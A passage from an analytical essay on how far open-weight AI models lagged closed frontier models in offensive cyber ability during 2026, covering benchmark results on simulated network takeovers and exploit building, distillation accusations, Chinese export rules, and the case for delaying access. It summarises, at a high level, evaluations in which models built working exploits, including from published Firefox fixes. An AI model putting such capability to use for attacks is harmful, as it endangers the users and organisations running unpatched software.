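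In the summer, the best open-weight models were still well short of the first Mythos. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap by matching each open model with a closed one that performed similarly and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, from February. On the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. That puts it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. AISI considers the simulated-network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

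An American test, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), supported the smaller figure, also finding the model's hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. Neither result showed how long an open-weight model would take to catch up with Mythos Preview, which was a much larger jump than the models before it.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July, with its weights due by the 27th. It finished the simulated network once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 22 for the early version of Mythos Preview and 28.5 for the best American models in July. It did worse at exploits, never managing to run code of its choice on ExploitBench, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

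Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month later, on 14 August, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had warned of the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses the company's other name, gives its ExploitBench score as 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's. This is believable, since UK AISI and CAISI had measured the predecessor at 24%.

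Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 steps on ExploitBench, or about 62%. If the scores are comparable, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos at reasoning about flaws but was still somewhat behind at exploiting them.

The table shows the number of months after 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. For GLM-5.3, the end date is the planned release of the weights, around 28 August.

| Model | Who could use it | Months after Mythos Preview | Result | Mythos Preview's result |
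|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Public, with safeguards | Under 1 | Network finished in 2 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 (early version) |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved users | 1–2 | Network finished in best attempt | Also finished |
| Best public closed models | Public, with safeguards | 3.5 at most | Network finished in 6 or 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 (later version) |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, once downloaded | Not reached at 3.5 | Network finished in 1 of 10 | 3 or 6 of 10 |
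| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, once downloaded | Not quite reached at 4.7 | 54% on ExploitBench | About 62% |

Experts disagree about whether GLM-5.3 counts as an open-weight Mythos. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 too could build complete exploits without human help. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, also thought it had crossed the threshold. But Barry combined several tests for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that GLM-5.3 scored about where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both assessments can be right, because Fasano and colleagues described a kind of ability and Barry measured how much of it the model had.

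GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models in simulated attacks. Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Closed models have meanwhile become more capable. AISI has built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, with safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 never did. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model this capable by about the middle of 2027. A release policy could still delay the spread of the abilities closed models had reached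 by December, even if it fails to contain those they had in April.

### Training on other models' outputs

How long the lag lasts depends partly on how Chinese companies are catching up. One method is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

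On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

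If the American official is right, American companies could lengthen the lag by blocking customers who harvest answers in bulk. If the people close to the developers are right, Chinese models would keep improving even with such blocking, though perhaps more slowly.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. If Moonshot trained it on answers from public American models, it would have seen few exploits, because those models' safeguards block most requests for them. Safeguards would then slow down rival companies as well as criminals. The evidence is slight, though, because Moonshot may just have put less effort into hacking skills. GLM-5.3's much better score a month later also shows that a Chinese company could close much of the gap quickly.

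### Limits in China

The American government can't decide what Z.ai or Moonshot publishes, so the future of open-weight models depends heavily on China's policy. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims and said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

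The draft covers running restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which the American order of June treated as an export. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which should include GLM-5.3's weights. Future open-source exports would get simplified licensing, so China could in principle delay a dangerous model and keep its policy of publishing most models. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

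Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that at least one Chinese developer accepts some responsibility for what it publishes. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that the company released the weights under a licence that lets anyone change and reuse them. After that, neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government could control them.

### Is the delay worth its cost?

Some people conclude from the short lag that limiting access is pointless and that defenders everywhere should have the best tools. In a 26 June newsletter, "Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot", Uren (2026) argued that such abilities could no longer be kept in safe hands. He took the Five Eyes agencies' warning as a sign that they agreed. He was somewhat early, since the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, reached only step 11 of the 32-step network on average.

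In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe makes a better argument for GLM-5.2's importance. He says that no single task holds most criminals back, so they could gain a great deal from a private assistant that is fairly good at many tasks. That fits what Anthropic found when it caught people misusing its weaker models. Limiting access to Mythos doesn't limit access to such an assistant.

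According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. Z.ai and its partners say they used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. A small bank could use the same model without anyone's approval, but people attacking the bank could too.

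Others conclude instead that a short lag makes every month more valuable. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" in which defenders with the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities. Fasano and colleagues say Glasswing's members used this time to find flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

The case against limits holds only if attackers will soon get something nearly as good elsewhere, too few flaws will be repaired in the meantime to matter, and the excluded defenders could make good use of the model. The case for limits holds only if approved defenders find the flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, users install the patches before an equivalent model arrives, and the people left out lose less than everybody gains from the delay.

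About 20 weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. If a developer takes two weeks to write a patch and the typical organisation takes another six to install it, at least half of the affected organisations could have fixed flaws reported in the first 12 weeks, up to the end of June, before the weights were released. So the delay was long enough to be useful. But Anthropic knew of patches for only about an eighth of the flaws it had reported by November, so much of the open-source repair work either didn't happen or went unrecorded. Large companies fixing their own products, such as Mozilla, probably used the time better.

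GLM-5.3 has also made slow patching more dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. It worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computing. If a victim just visited a web page, an attacker could read files on their computer or steal saved passwords. Comparing old and new code in this way used to take a skilled person, so a fix released in May helped attackers less than the same fix released in October, which is another reason to value the early months.

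The calm after GLM-5.3's release seemed at first to support those who think limits are pointless. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert quotes his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if somebody had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. By 30 October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he still largely held this view but was "nervous about it" and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

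His evidence can't settle the matter, because defenders had already been making repairs for nearly five months when GLM-5.3 arrived. One would expect a quiet September whether the abilities were never very dangerous or the head start had worked. An accidental release in April would have come before nearly all the repairs.

A delay of several months seems to have been worthwhile, mainly because the companies that make the most widely used software could use the time. But the argument for shutting out other defenders weakens as attackers get equivalent tools. Anthropic didn't open Mythos to general applications until 6 October, more than five weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3. During those weeks, a small bank without access had to wait for Mythos, which Anthropic was withholding partly to keep it from criminals, even though criminals already had a free model that was nearly as good.
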